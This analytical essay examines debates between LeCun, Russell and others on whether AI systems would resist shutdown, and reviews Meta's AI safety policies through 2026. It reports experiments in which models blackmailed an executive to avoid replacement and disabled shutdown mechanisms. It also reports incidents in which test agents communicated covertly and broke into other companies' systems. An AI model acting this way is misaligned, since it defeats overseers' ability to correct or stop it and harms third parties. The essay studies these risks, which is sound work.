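Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, illustrated this with a robot that gets 1 point for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a person will switch it off on the way, its expected reward is 0.9. If it can first press a button that disables the person, its expected reward is 1. A program that always picks the action with the highest expected reward will press the button, even if the chance of a shutdown is one in a million.

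In this model, the robot acts to preserve itself although nobody gave it a survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and he was right about the model as he defined it. How closely a real machine would resemble the model is an open question.

### The exchange of 2019

Russell gave the example in a Facebook discussion that followed LeCun's link to the *Terminator* essay. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. LeCun said he understood the argument but it applied only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines yet stupid enough to give them foolish objectives without safeguards. He compared the argument to warning that cars without brakes would kill people.

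In the coffee example, such a safeguard is easy to add. Pressing the button raises the expected reward by only 0.1, so a penalty of 0.2 points for harming a person would stop the robot from pressing it.

A penalty covers only what its author thought of. Zador argued that killing people would rarely be the best plan, since an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He meant this as reassurance, but Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. A penalty for harming people would not prevent the force field, because it harms nobody.

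LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true if its task is to deliver one cup, but another participant had mentioned the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market, which is never finished.

Zador had a better objection, that attacking people is risky for a robot that is not all-powerful, because they may retaliate. Suppose the person switches the robot off if its attempt to disable them fails. The robot then gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. A weak robot would leave the person alone, but a robot with the same goal and a 95 per cent chance of success would not. Zador's objection therefore gives good grounds for trusting weak machines, but a machine's good behaviour while it is weak is little evidence of what it would do later. LeCun's plan to test systems as they gradually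 improve has to deal with this problem.

The two sides also argued about Facebook itself. LeCun said that objectives must be easy to change when problems appear, and cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, since the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them. Both had a point. LeCun had said it would take unbelievable stupidity to give a superintelligent machine a bad objective, yet competent engineers had chosen one for Facebook. They could change it because the system did nothing to stop them.

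Bengio, acting as mediator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not. If everyone would die in the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases, the expected number of deaths would be about 8 million. A person could therefore share almost all of LeCun's confidence and still want a good deal of research.

By the end of the debate, LeCun had listed the points he hoped they agreed on, including that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives and that people must therefore be able to update a machine's objectives. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objectives were bad and could not be changed. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout complains that nobody in the exchange asked the right question, which was how probable it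 is that seeking power would be the best strategy, given the objectives a machine might plausibly have. The complaint is fair, because Russell had shown that this could happen and LeCun that it need not, but neither had estimated how often it would.

### The Munk Debate and its vote

At the Munk Debate in June 2023, LeCun again argued that people would build machines to be docile. Mitchell, who argued on his side, rejected the motion because she thought superhuman AI was too far off to take seriously, while LeCun thought it was coming and that people would keep it under control.

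The share of the audience who agreed that AI research posed an existential threat fell from 67 per cent before the debate to 64 per cent afterwards, according to figures quoted in a comment on von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the side that gains votes wins.

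The result is weak evidence. Von Wendt reports that the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers collected the second vote by email, so people who had lost interest may not have replied. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net change of three points could occur even if many more people switched in opposite directions.

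*Munk Debate on AI* quotes Bengio as saying on stage that LeCun must believe there was a safety problem to fix, since he had been proposing solutions to it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compared the problem to fires in cities. An outsider can say that fires rarely spread through a city, while the fire chief has to treat them as a serious danger every day, and both are right if the fire department does its job. In *Munk AI debate* (2023), Byrnes concluded that he and LeCun mainly disagreed about whether anyone knew how to build a subservient machine. LeCun thought he knew how, at least in outline.

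### How objective-driven AI would choose

LeCun's outline was objective-driven AI. LeCun (2023) showed it in slides dated 21 July, three days after the release of Llama 2, and the Harvard slides describe how it would work. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. The system then considers a sequence of actions, and its world model predicts the state that would follow each one. A cost module scores the predictions, and the system searches for the sequence with the lowest total:

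total cost = task cost of the outcome + guardrail costs at every step

LeCun's example was a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The task cost is the distance left to Paris, so the system looks for plans that reduce it by going down to the street, finding a taxi and getting to the airport. If the world model predicts that the taxi would have to drive onto a crowded pavement to arrive in time for the flight, the guardrail cost of that step should rule the plan out.

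Whether the design rules this out depends on how the system combines the costs. If it only adds them together, a large enough gain on the task could outweigh a breach of the guardrail. To get the guarantee LeCun described to TIME, the system would have to reject every plan that breaks a guardrail, however well the plan serves the task.

Uncertainty makes this harder. LeCun's slides allow a system to plan for either the average outcome or the worst one. Every taxi ride carries some small chance of killing a pedestrian, so a system that rejected any plan with a possible fatal outcome could never order a taxi. A system that considered only the average outcome might accept a small chance of a catastrophe. Somebody has to choose an acceptable level of risk, as aviation regulators do.

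### Byrnes's objection

The basic motives would come from a part of the cost module that LeCun called the intrinsic cost. It measures the machine's "discomfort", which a separate trainable part learns to predict. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, collected the passages about the intrinsic cost from LeCun's paper proposing the design. These passages mention pain, hunger (a low battery, for a robot) and curiosity, along with pleasure in human company and in the joy of people nearby.

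Byrnes objected first that hunger, pain and curiosity would themselves encourage a machine to seek power. If a robot dislikes a low battery and predicts that people may not recharge it, the robot has a reason to secure its own electricity supply. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's assurance that machines would have no drive for self-preservation. Byrnes argued that removing hunger would not solve the problem, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives, and that removing curiosity might leave a machine unable to learn.

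Byrnes's second objection was that nobody knows how to write down the motives that would make a machine kind. LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer might implement them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate how happy the humans in it look and whether they are praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict those ratings, freeze it, and install it in the cost module.

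A robot could then get a nearly perfect score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It could also find or make videos that triggered high ratings. The frozen network would have learned from ordinary scenes, so a machine that searches thousands of unusual plans for the best score will tend to find those the network misjudges most. A reward model in RLHF has the same weakness. Byrnes guessed that some failure of this general kind was fairly likely and saw no strong reason to expect the design to avoid one, though he did not say that a robot would carry out the heroin plan itself.

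His objection undermines the claim that LeCun already had a solution. In 2023 LeCun's architecture had a place for safe motives, but nobody had worked out what to put there. The objection does not show that the design is impossible to make safe. Some people are kind, so some mechanism for kindness exists, and a later reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to LeCun's design that might meet the objection.

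LeCun's general answer was that people would refine guardrails as they refine laws. He thought this would be easier with machines than with people, because lawmakers can only threaten people with punishment, while engineers can change a machine's objective directly. This is a real advantage, but a machine that plans ahead may predict that changing its objective would stop it from achieving its current one, which would give it a reason to prevent the change.

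His own paper, however, requires that nobody be able to modify the intrinsic cost, so that the machine cannot drift into bad behaviour. Developers who found a mistake in that cost would have to switch the machine off and build another. The coffee robot problem then returns, unless the first version of the guardrails already makes the machine accept a shutdown.

### Tests on language models

In 2019 LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because systems learned from an objective in advance and then carried out their task without using it. By 2025 developers were giving language models goals in plain words and letting them choose the steps, so researchers could start looking for the behaviour Russell had described.

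In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with a harmless business goal managed a company's email. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model with a system that had a different goal. The researchers recorded how often each model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

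| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adapted scenario) | 12% |

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a much lower rate than the other models in the table, but its figure is not directly comparable because the researchers used an adapted version of the scenario. The low rate could mean that Meta's training had worked or that the model was worse at spotting the opportunity.

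The setting was highly artificial. The researchers placed the affair in plain view and closed off most of the harmless ways to protect the goal. They said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. Still, they had not instructed the models to preserve themselves or to harm anyone. In a related scenario about leaking company secrets, no model leaked anything when the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement.

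Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs in which it wrote that it believed the situation was real, against 6.5 per cent of runs in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. This comparison does not prove that the belief changed the behaviour, but if the belief did change it, testing in a sandbox would make such a model look safer than it is.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of Palisade Research, tested a case closer to the coffee robot in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models a simple task and warned them that a shutdown would interrupt it. Several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism despite instructions not to interfere. In some versions of the test, a model did so in up to 97 per cent of runs.

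But the wording of the instructions mattered a lot. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, examined an earlier version of this test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had treated finishing the task as its main goal. When they told it clearly that accepting the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting, and so did two OpenAI models. The result supports Russell's claim that a machine can resist shutdown without a survival instinct. It also supports LeCun's claim that a simple safeguard can remove the behaviour, at least in a small test where the developers know what to forbid.

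Neither experiment isolates instrumental reasoning, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of blackmail and of computers that refuse to be switched off. LeCun's Harvard slides list mimicking behaviour from training data as a weakness of LLMs. He had said that critics projected human nature onto machines, but developers may do so much more literally when they train a model on human writing. He could reasonably add that both experiments tested the kind of system he had always called unsafe, and that nobody had yet tested the kind he proposed.

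### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

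METR concluded that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation scored them, and less by stealing the answers. Nothing in that finding suggests that they wanted to rule anyone. They apparently treated a real company's systems as a source of information about their test. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, in which an ordinary goal is pursued by harmful means.

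OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks, so a break-in is less surprising than it would be from an agent booking flights. And researchers infer an agent's motives partly from what it writes, which may not accurately explain why it acted.

The incident also bears on LeCun's remark in Paris that an AI system would still run in a data centre with an off switch. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it then moved to contain them. The agents did not defeat the off switch, but OpenAI did not know it had a reason to use it until more than a week after the attack began.

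### From harmful means to a takeover

A takeover by a superintelligence would require much more than this. The machine would need a goal better served by keeping control than by giving it back, and the ability to defeat people trying to stop it. The agents in July were apparently trying to find out how a test worked, and people discovered what they had done and responded. The models that resorted to blackmail did so in a story researchers had written. Better training may make such behaviour rarer as models improve, just as clearer instructions did in the shutdown test.

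However, the same evidence gives little support to LeCun's reassurance. He argued that machines would be safe because nobody would build in a wish to dominate, but nobody had built one into these models. Leaving out that wish does not prevent a harmful action that is useful for an ordinary goal. Developers must instead make the system reject harmful means that they may not have thought of.

LeCun's other proposed defence was to have better AI systems deal with bad ones, as police deal with criminals. Byrnes pointed out that this works only if somebody already knows how to build good ones. Developers could learn more by testing whether increasingly able models reject harmful means even when they think nobody is watching and they would succeed. The coffee robot with a 95 per cent chance of success would fail that test, although it had passed every earlier one.

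## Open release and restraint: what Meta promised and what it did

In June 2023, LeCun responded to fears about unsafe AI by telling the BBC, "If you realise it's not safe you just don't build it," NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity* reported. He also said it would be a "huge mistake" to keep AI research "under lock and key". These remarks cover most of the policy that Meta's leaders defended that year, which was that companies should publish their models and governments should leave research alone, because developers would stop if a system turned out to be dangerous.

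Nobody could check that last assumption in 2023, when Meta's leaders considered their models far too weak to threaten anyone. By July 2026, Meta had a model that crossed the company's own threshold for high risk.

### Why Meta published its models

Meta's main safety argument for publishing Llama 2's weights was that a large community of developers would find faults Meta's own staff had missed. The idea comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report a security flaw, and everyone gets the fix in the next update.

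The first half of this worked for Llama 2. Outside researchers found that the system prompt caused false refusals, and Meta stopped recommending it. The second half works less well for models. A bank that runs open-source software will install a repair, but someone who downloaded Llama 2 to misuse it would rather keep the faulty version, and could undo the safety training anyway. Openness therefore helps most with faults that users want fixed.

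In July 2023, Wendy Hall compared the release to a template for a nuclear bomb and, according to The Irish Times, said that nobody could regulate the model. Clegg rejected the comparison and said firms were not at a "T-junction" where they could choose whether to open-source, since "models are being open-sourced all the time already".

His reply about the bomb was well supported, given how limited Llama 2 was. His second reply is weaker. Releasing a model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already available, but that cannot excuse a company that releases the most capable one. Llama 2 was among the strongest open models of its day, so Meta was close to being that company.

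### Rules, rivals and motives

LeCun argued in the Financial Times in October 2023 that early regulation would entrench the large firms. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a government requires $5 million of testing before anyone may release a model. A company with an AI budget of $5 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on testing, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. A university group that gives its model away would have no sales to recover the cost.

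This is a good argument against a rule that treats all developers alike, but a much weaker one against a rule that applies only to models above a certain training cost, because that rule would mainly affect the large firms.

Clegg made a looser case that autumn, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* that he compared the fears to earlier "moral panics" about video games, radio and the bicycle. He also recalled predictions from ten years earlier that truck drivers would be gone by 2023. The point about truck drivers is fair, since people often expect new technology too soon. But Clegg listed only alarms that proved false, and a critic could cite warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol.

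Andrew Ng went further and questioned the motives behind the warnings. He said that many large companies would find it convenient not to compete with open models, and that no regulation was better than what governments were proposing. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about extinction, which a commercial plot would not explain. That is a strong answer for Hinton himself, but it doesn't address the motives of companies that were still selling models.

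Critics made the same charge against Meta. The company earned its money from advertising, so it could give a language model away without losing sales, and a free model made its rivals' paid ones harder to sell. Critics repeated the charge in 2026, when Zuckerberg published an essay about superintelligence. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* called the future he described "primarily good for Meta", and PPC Land noted that he never mentioned advertising.

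Both sides had a motive, and a motive doesn't make an argument wrong. But if Meta favoured openness because it was behind and had no model worth selling, as its critics charged, it should have become less open once it caught up.

The fear that regulators would crush open models had not come true in the United States by August 2026. The Trump administration was preparing voluntary safety tests for advanced AI and told developers that the tests would not cover open-weights models such as Llama, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

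### A laboratory for superintelligence

In February 2025, Meta's Frontier AI Framework set conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. LeCun had said that developers would not build an unsafe system, and the framework made something like that company policy. It at least committed Meta to deciding in advance what counted as unsafe.

That April, Llama 4 fell short of expectations. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta had just agreed to invest more than $14 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and head of the division.

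A month later, Zuckerberg wrote in a letter that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He added that superintelligence could bring new kinds of safety risk, so Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. 444's *Zuckerberg* (2025), a Hungarian report on the letter, noted that he did not explain exactly what he meant by superintelligence.

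Meta's newest model was a disappointment when Zuckerberg wrote this, so he was announcing caution about systems he expected to build rather than responding to a dangerous one Meta already had. LeCun, who thought the whole industry was pursuing the wrong kind of system, left Meta that November.

### Muse Spark and the high-risk threshold

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta put it into its assistant, Meta AI, and let selected partners connect their software to it in a private preview, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*. In 2023, by contrast, anyone who accepted the company's terms could download Llama 2.

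That day Meta also replaced its framework with what *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". Under the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company assesses catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. In 2023 Meta's chief AI scientist had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as ridiculous, but less than three years later the company was testing whether people might lose control of its models.

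In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable in all three areas for the model's use within Meta AI. That finding would not apply to a downloaded copy, because its owner could remove the safeguards. Meta therefore had a safety reason to withhold the weights, whatever its other reasons were.

In its 9 July evaluation report for the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) disclosed that without safeguards the model had reached the "high risk" threshold in every area except loss of control, where it stayed at "moderate or lower". Meta then added several layers of protection, concluded that these had brought the risk down to "moderate or lower" in every area, and released the model.

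So when Meta found a serious risk, it kept building and added protections. That is reasonable if the protections work, and it is closer to the repeated correction LeCun described than to his advice not to build. But Meta's own teams ran the evaluation and validated the protections, and the company stood to gain from a launch. Outside readers can see that Meta followed a procedure, but they have less basis for judging whether it set its threshold for acceptable risk in the right place.

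### The test that reached a real company

On 5 August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, an independent firm that tests models for Meta, had set up the test wrongly and given the model internet access. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reported that Meta called the mistake inadvertent and promised a full account once it had the facts. The Information, which broke the story, wrote that the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. The Straits Times reported that The Information had identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

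Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape", meaning the model had not found its own way out of the closed test environment. It was the same fault in the test setup that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. OpenAI's case was different because its agent had exploited an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet.

A model that attacks what it can reach during a hacking test may only be doing its assigned task, so the incident is poor evidence that Muse Spark had goals of its own. It is better evidence of problems with the test environment. LeCun had expected sandboxes to contain early systems, but a setup error let the model reach a real company without any superhuman cunning, and people did not notice in time to prevent the break-in.

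A defender of LeCun's position could say that engineers learn from small failures like this one. The harm was apparently limited, Irregular said it had no open issues left, and it was writing guidance for other testers. These facts support that argument, but the incident also shows that careful firms can get containment wrong, which is worrying if some later failure is too large to learn from.

### Safety as a balance of power

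Five days after that disclosure, Zuckerberg set out his general view in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He expected superintelligence within the next few years and listed human control over it among the concerns Meta had to address. Yet he called the usual idea of alignment "fundamentally flawed", arguing that people want different things, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone. He proposed giving many people and businesses their own superintelligent agents, which would check one another as competitors do in a market.

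He gave the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone did, he argued, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applied the same reasoning to hacking, arguing that widely available tools would help defenders find and fix security holes. He pointed out that companies handling recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, had relied on open models to patch their systems.

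The lawyer example works because a court gives both sides time to answer before anyone loses. In other conflicts, whoever moves first has the advantage. Suppose one person uses a capable AI system to design a dangerous virus and another uses an equally capable system to design a vaccine. The virus can spread before the vaccine has gone through factories and clinics. Zuckerberg conceded that biological risk called for more humility because there were few precedents. He favoured controlling physical materials and said that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. This again assumes that people will be able to recover from the first harmful example.

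He also proposed an unusual test of whether alignment had succeeded. If billions of people were using and scrutinising personal agents, he wrote, developers would have solved alignment to individuals' interests, because people would not adopt agents they could not trust. This adapts the argument about many outside developers, replacing programmers with users.

Wide adoption shows that people find a product useful, but there is strong evidence against treating it as proof that the product serves their interests. In experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people approved more of a model's answers after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more accurate. Facebook is an even closer example, because billions of people used it while the company was maximising clicks, an objective that LeCun himself said it had to change.

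Platformer criticised Zuckerberg for redefining AI safety as a question of how power is distributed instead of whether people can control the systems. The criticism is mostly right, though he did discuss control in one important case, AI that can improve itself. He wrote that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. It could then run on a small share of the world's computers and still have more effective computing power than everyone else combined. He proposed that Meta and other companies devote most of their computing power to people's own goals and only some of it to self-improvement.

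On Zuckerberg's own figures, a self-improving system could outweigh everyone else's systems even if they held most of the world's computing power. If it ran on 1 per cent of that power and used it 100 times as efficiently, it would have the equivalent of 100 units, against 99 for everybody else. To keep the balance, developers would also have to pass its discoveries on to other people's agents quickly, or several companies would have to reach self-improvement at about the same time. Zuckerberg mentioned the second possibility but did not say how to ensure it.

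The essay also said Meta would let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing a model and review whether each release met them. Zuckerberg wrote that no single person, himself included, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. This is an improvement on a promise by one executive, even if he still controls the company. But the directors' new powers concern releases, so they would not obviously cover a hacking test before launch, or a model that Meta trained and kept for its own use, which Zuckerberg called the most dangerous scenario.

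Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, said Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to bring about a pause. Zuckerberg opposed delay, warning that holding up American models by even a month could let foreign developers overtake them. Instead of a fixed review period, he proposed that companies give the government early versions of their models during training. His concern was the American lead, whereas LeCun had objected to regulation in 2023 for the sake of small developers.

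### Whether one company can slow down alone

In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg argued that this was unnecessary. He wrote on 15 September that a company that considered a model unsafe should delay or stop it without waiting for competitors, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic*. His example was Muse, the personal assistant Meta had launched that month. Meta had delayed it several months for more safety and security testing, without asking anyone else to wait.

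The delay is the best evidence that Meta kept its promise of restraint. In August Zuckerberg had called even a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable", so by his own estimate he gave up a lot. The delay also supports his claim that caution need not ruin a company, since Muse became the most downloaded app in the United States soon after its launch.

He explained that companies have good reasons to be careful, because harm from their models would expose them to lawsuits and users would abandon assistants that ignored their wishes. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Meta was also having independent experts review its work, and that Zuckerberg encouraged other companies to do the same.

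These incentives work less well for very large harms than for an assistant that orders the wrong groceries, where the customer notices and complains. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) valued Meta at $1.8 trillion. Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so the threat of damages stops growing at about that amount, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

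What Zuckerberg wrote in August also conflicts with what he wrote in September. In August he argued that any company that did not devote substantial computing power to self-improving AI would inevitably fall behind. If so, a company that stops because it considers self-improvement unsafe will lose its place to one that continues. The company that stops avoids responsibility for the risky system, but the system gets built anyway. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, described this as a weakest-link problem, in which one large company that refuses to slow down can defeat an agreement among all the others.

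Zuckerberg could answer that an agreement among American companies has the same problem if Chinese developers do not join. That is a serious difficulty for supporters of a joint slowdown, but it does not help his own proposal, because a company that slows down alone has even less protection against being overtaken.

That September, Meta and other companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of AI, NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* reported. Zuckerberg played a key part in drawing it up, according to Búsqueda's *Zuckerberg afirma que Meta ya alcanzó “frontera” de IA*, although critics considered it far short of formal governance.

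### Muse Wonder and Wang's warning

Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026, and Zuckerberg said it had brought the company to the frontier of AI. Meta claimed the model beat the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on some tests. Forlini reported that Vals, an independent testing company, ranked it first on cybersecurity tasks. Meta kept the model closed and sold the best versions directly to businesses. According to Newsbricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding*, Meta said the model had the company's strongest safeguards yet against hacking and weapons of mass destruction, under a document now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

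In an interview about the launch, Zuckerberg said he was close to believing that AI "can be engineered with normal guardrails and built responsibly", NDTV Profit's *Meta AI* reported. He contrasted this with an "anthropomorphic vision" in which AI acts on its own. He declined to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. LeCun had expressed a similar view in 2023, when he compared AI to the turbojet and called fears of a takeover a projection of human nature.

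Wang sounded very different six weeks later, writing on 22 November that "Superintelligence is arriving." Two days earlier, a mathematician had announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem more than 160 years old, with help from Anthropic's Claude. Wang thought AI was already intelligent enough to greatly surpass people in every field and lacked only specialised knowledge, experiments and practical connections. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI system that could improve itself without limits, or of one a thousand times as capable as they were, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

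He also called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. He wrote that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* noted that he did not say whether Meta was on that path. In a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he gave three reasons to be proud of Meta's record: the Muse delay, the September accord and Zuckerberg's call to devote most computing power to customers.

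Wang warned about self-improvement without limits, and Zuckerberg wanted limits on it, so their views do not strictly contradict each other. But Wang also doubted that people could control a vastly superior system at all, which is hard to reconcile with relying on normal guardrails. As in 2023, Meta had no single position.

### Abandoned, or acted on

These events could mean that Meta gave up its 2023 position once superintelligence began to look possible, or that it had always intended to take precautions when capable systems existed, and then did so. The way it released its models initially seems to favour the first reading.

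| Model | Release | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Anyone who accepted Meta's terms could download the weights |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Users of Meta AI, and selected partners through a private preview |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Anyone could download the weights |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Customers, through Meta's own services |

Muse Glimmer, released the same day as Zuckerberg's essay, is small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta was therefore still publishing weights in 2026, but not those of its most capable model.

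Whether that was a reversal depends on whose 2023 argument is considered. Clegg defended the release of Llama 2 partly because the model was weak, which is consistent with refusing to release a strong one. LeCun objected to keeping AI research secret, so Muse Wonder is harder to reconcile with his view. His claim that nobody had a design for superintelligence is also absent from what Meta's leaders now say. The Free Press Journal reported that Wang believes the main scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved. LeCun did not change his mind about this, but the company adopted other people's view in place of his.

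The second reading fits the rest of the record better. Meta wrote down thresholds, tested its models against them, added protections when Muse Spark 1.1 crossed one, and delayed a product. Its chief executive still describes safety as engineering and opposes an industry-wide slowdown. These are roughly the practices that Meta's leaders said in 2023 would be enough, applied to stronger models.

Neither reading explains why Meta closed its best model just when it had one worth selling to businesses. The commercial explanation predicted that, but so does the safety explanation, since a more capable model is more dangerous in the wrong hands. The table therefore doesn't show which explanation is better. Meta could help settle this by publishing the test results that led it to withhold particular weights, and by releasing the weights of large models that passed its own tests. If it kept those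 models closed too, the commercial explanation would be the better one.

LeCun promised that developers would not build what they found unsafe, but Meta's record covers only the easier case, in which the company found risks it believed it could reduce, reduced them and launched. The harder case is a model that Meta cannot make safe while competitors are training something similar and a two-month lead is worth a great deal. The delay of Muse gives some reason to hope that Meta would stop, but the company expected to finish Muse.
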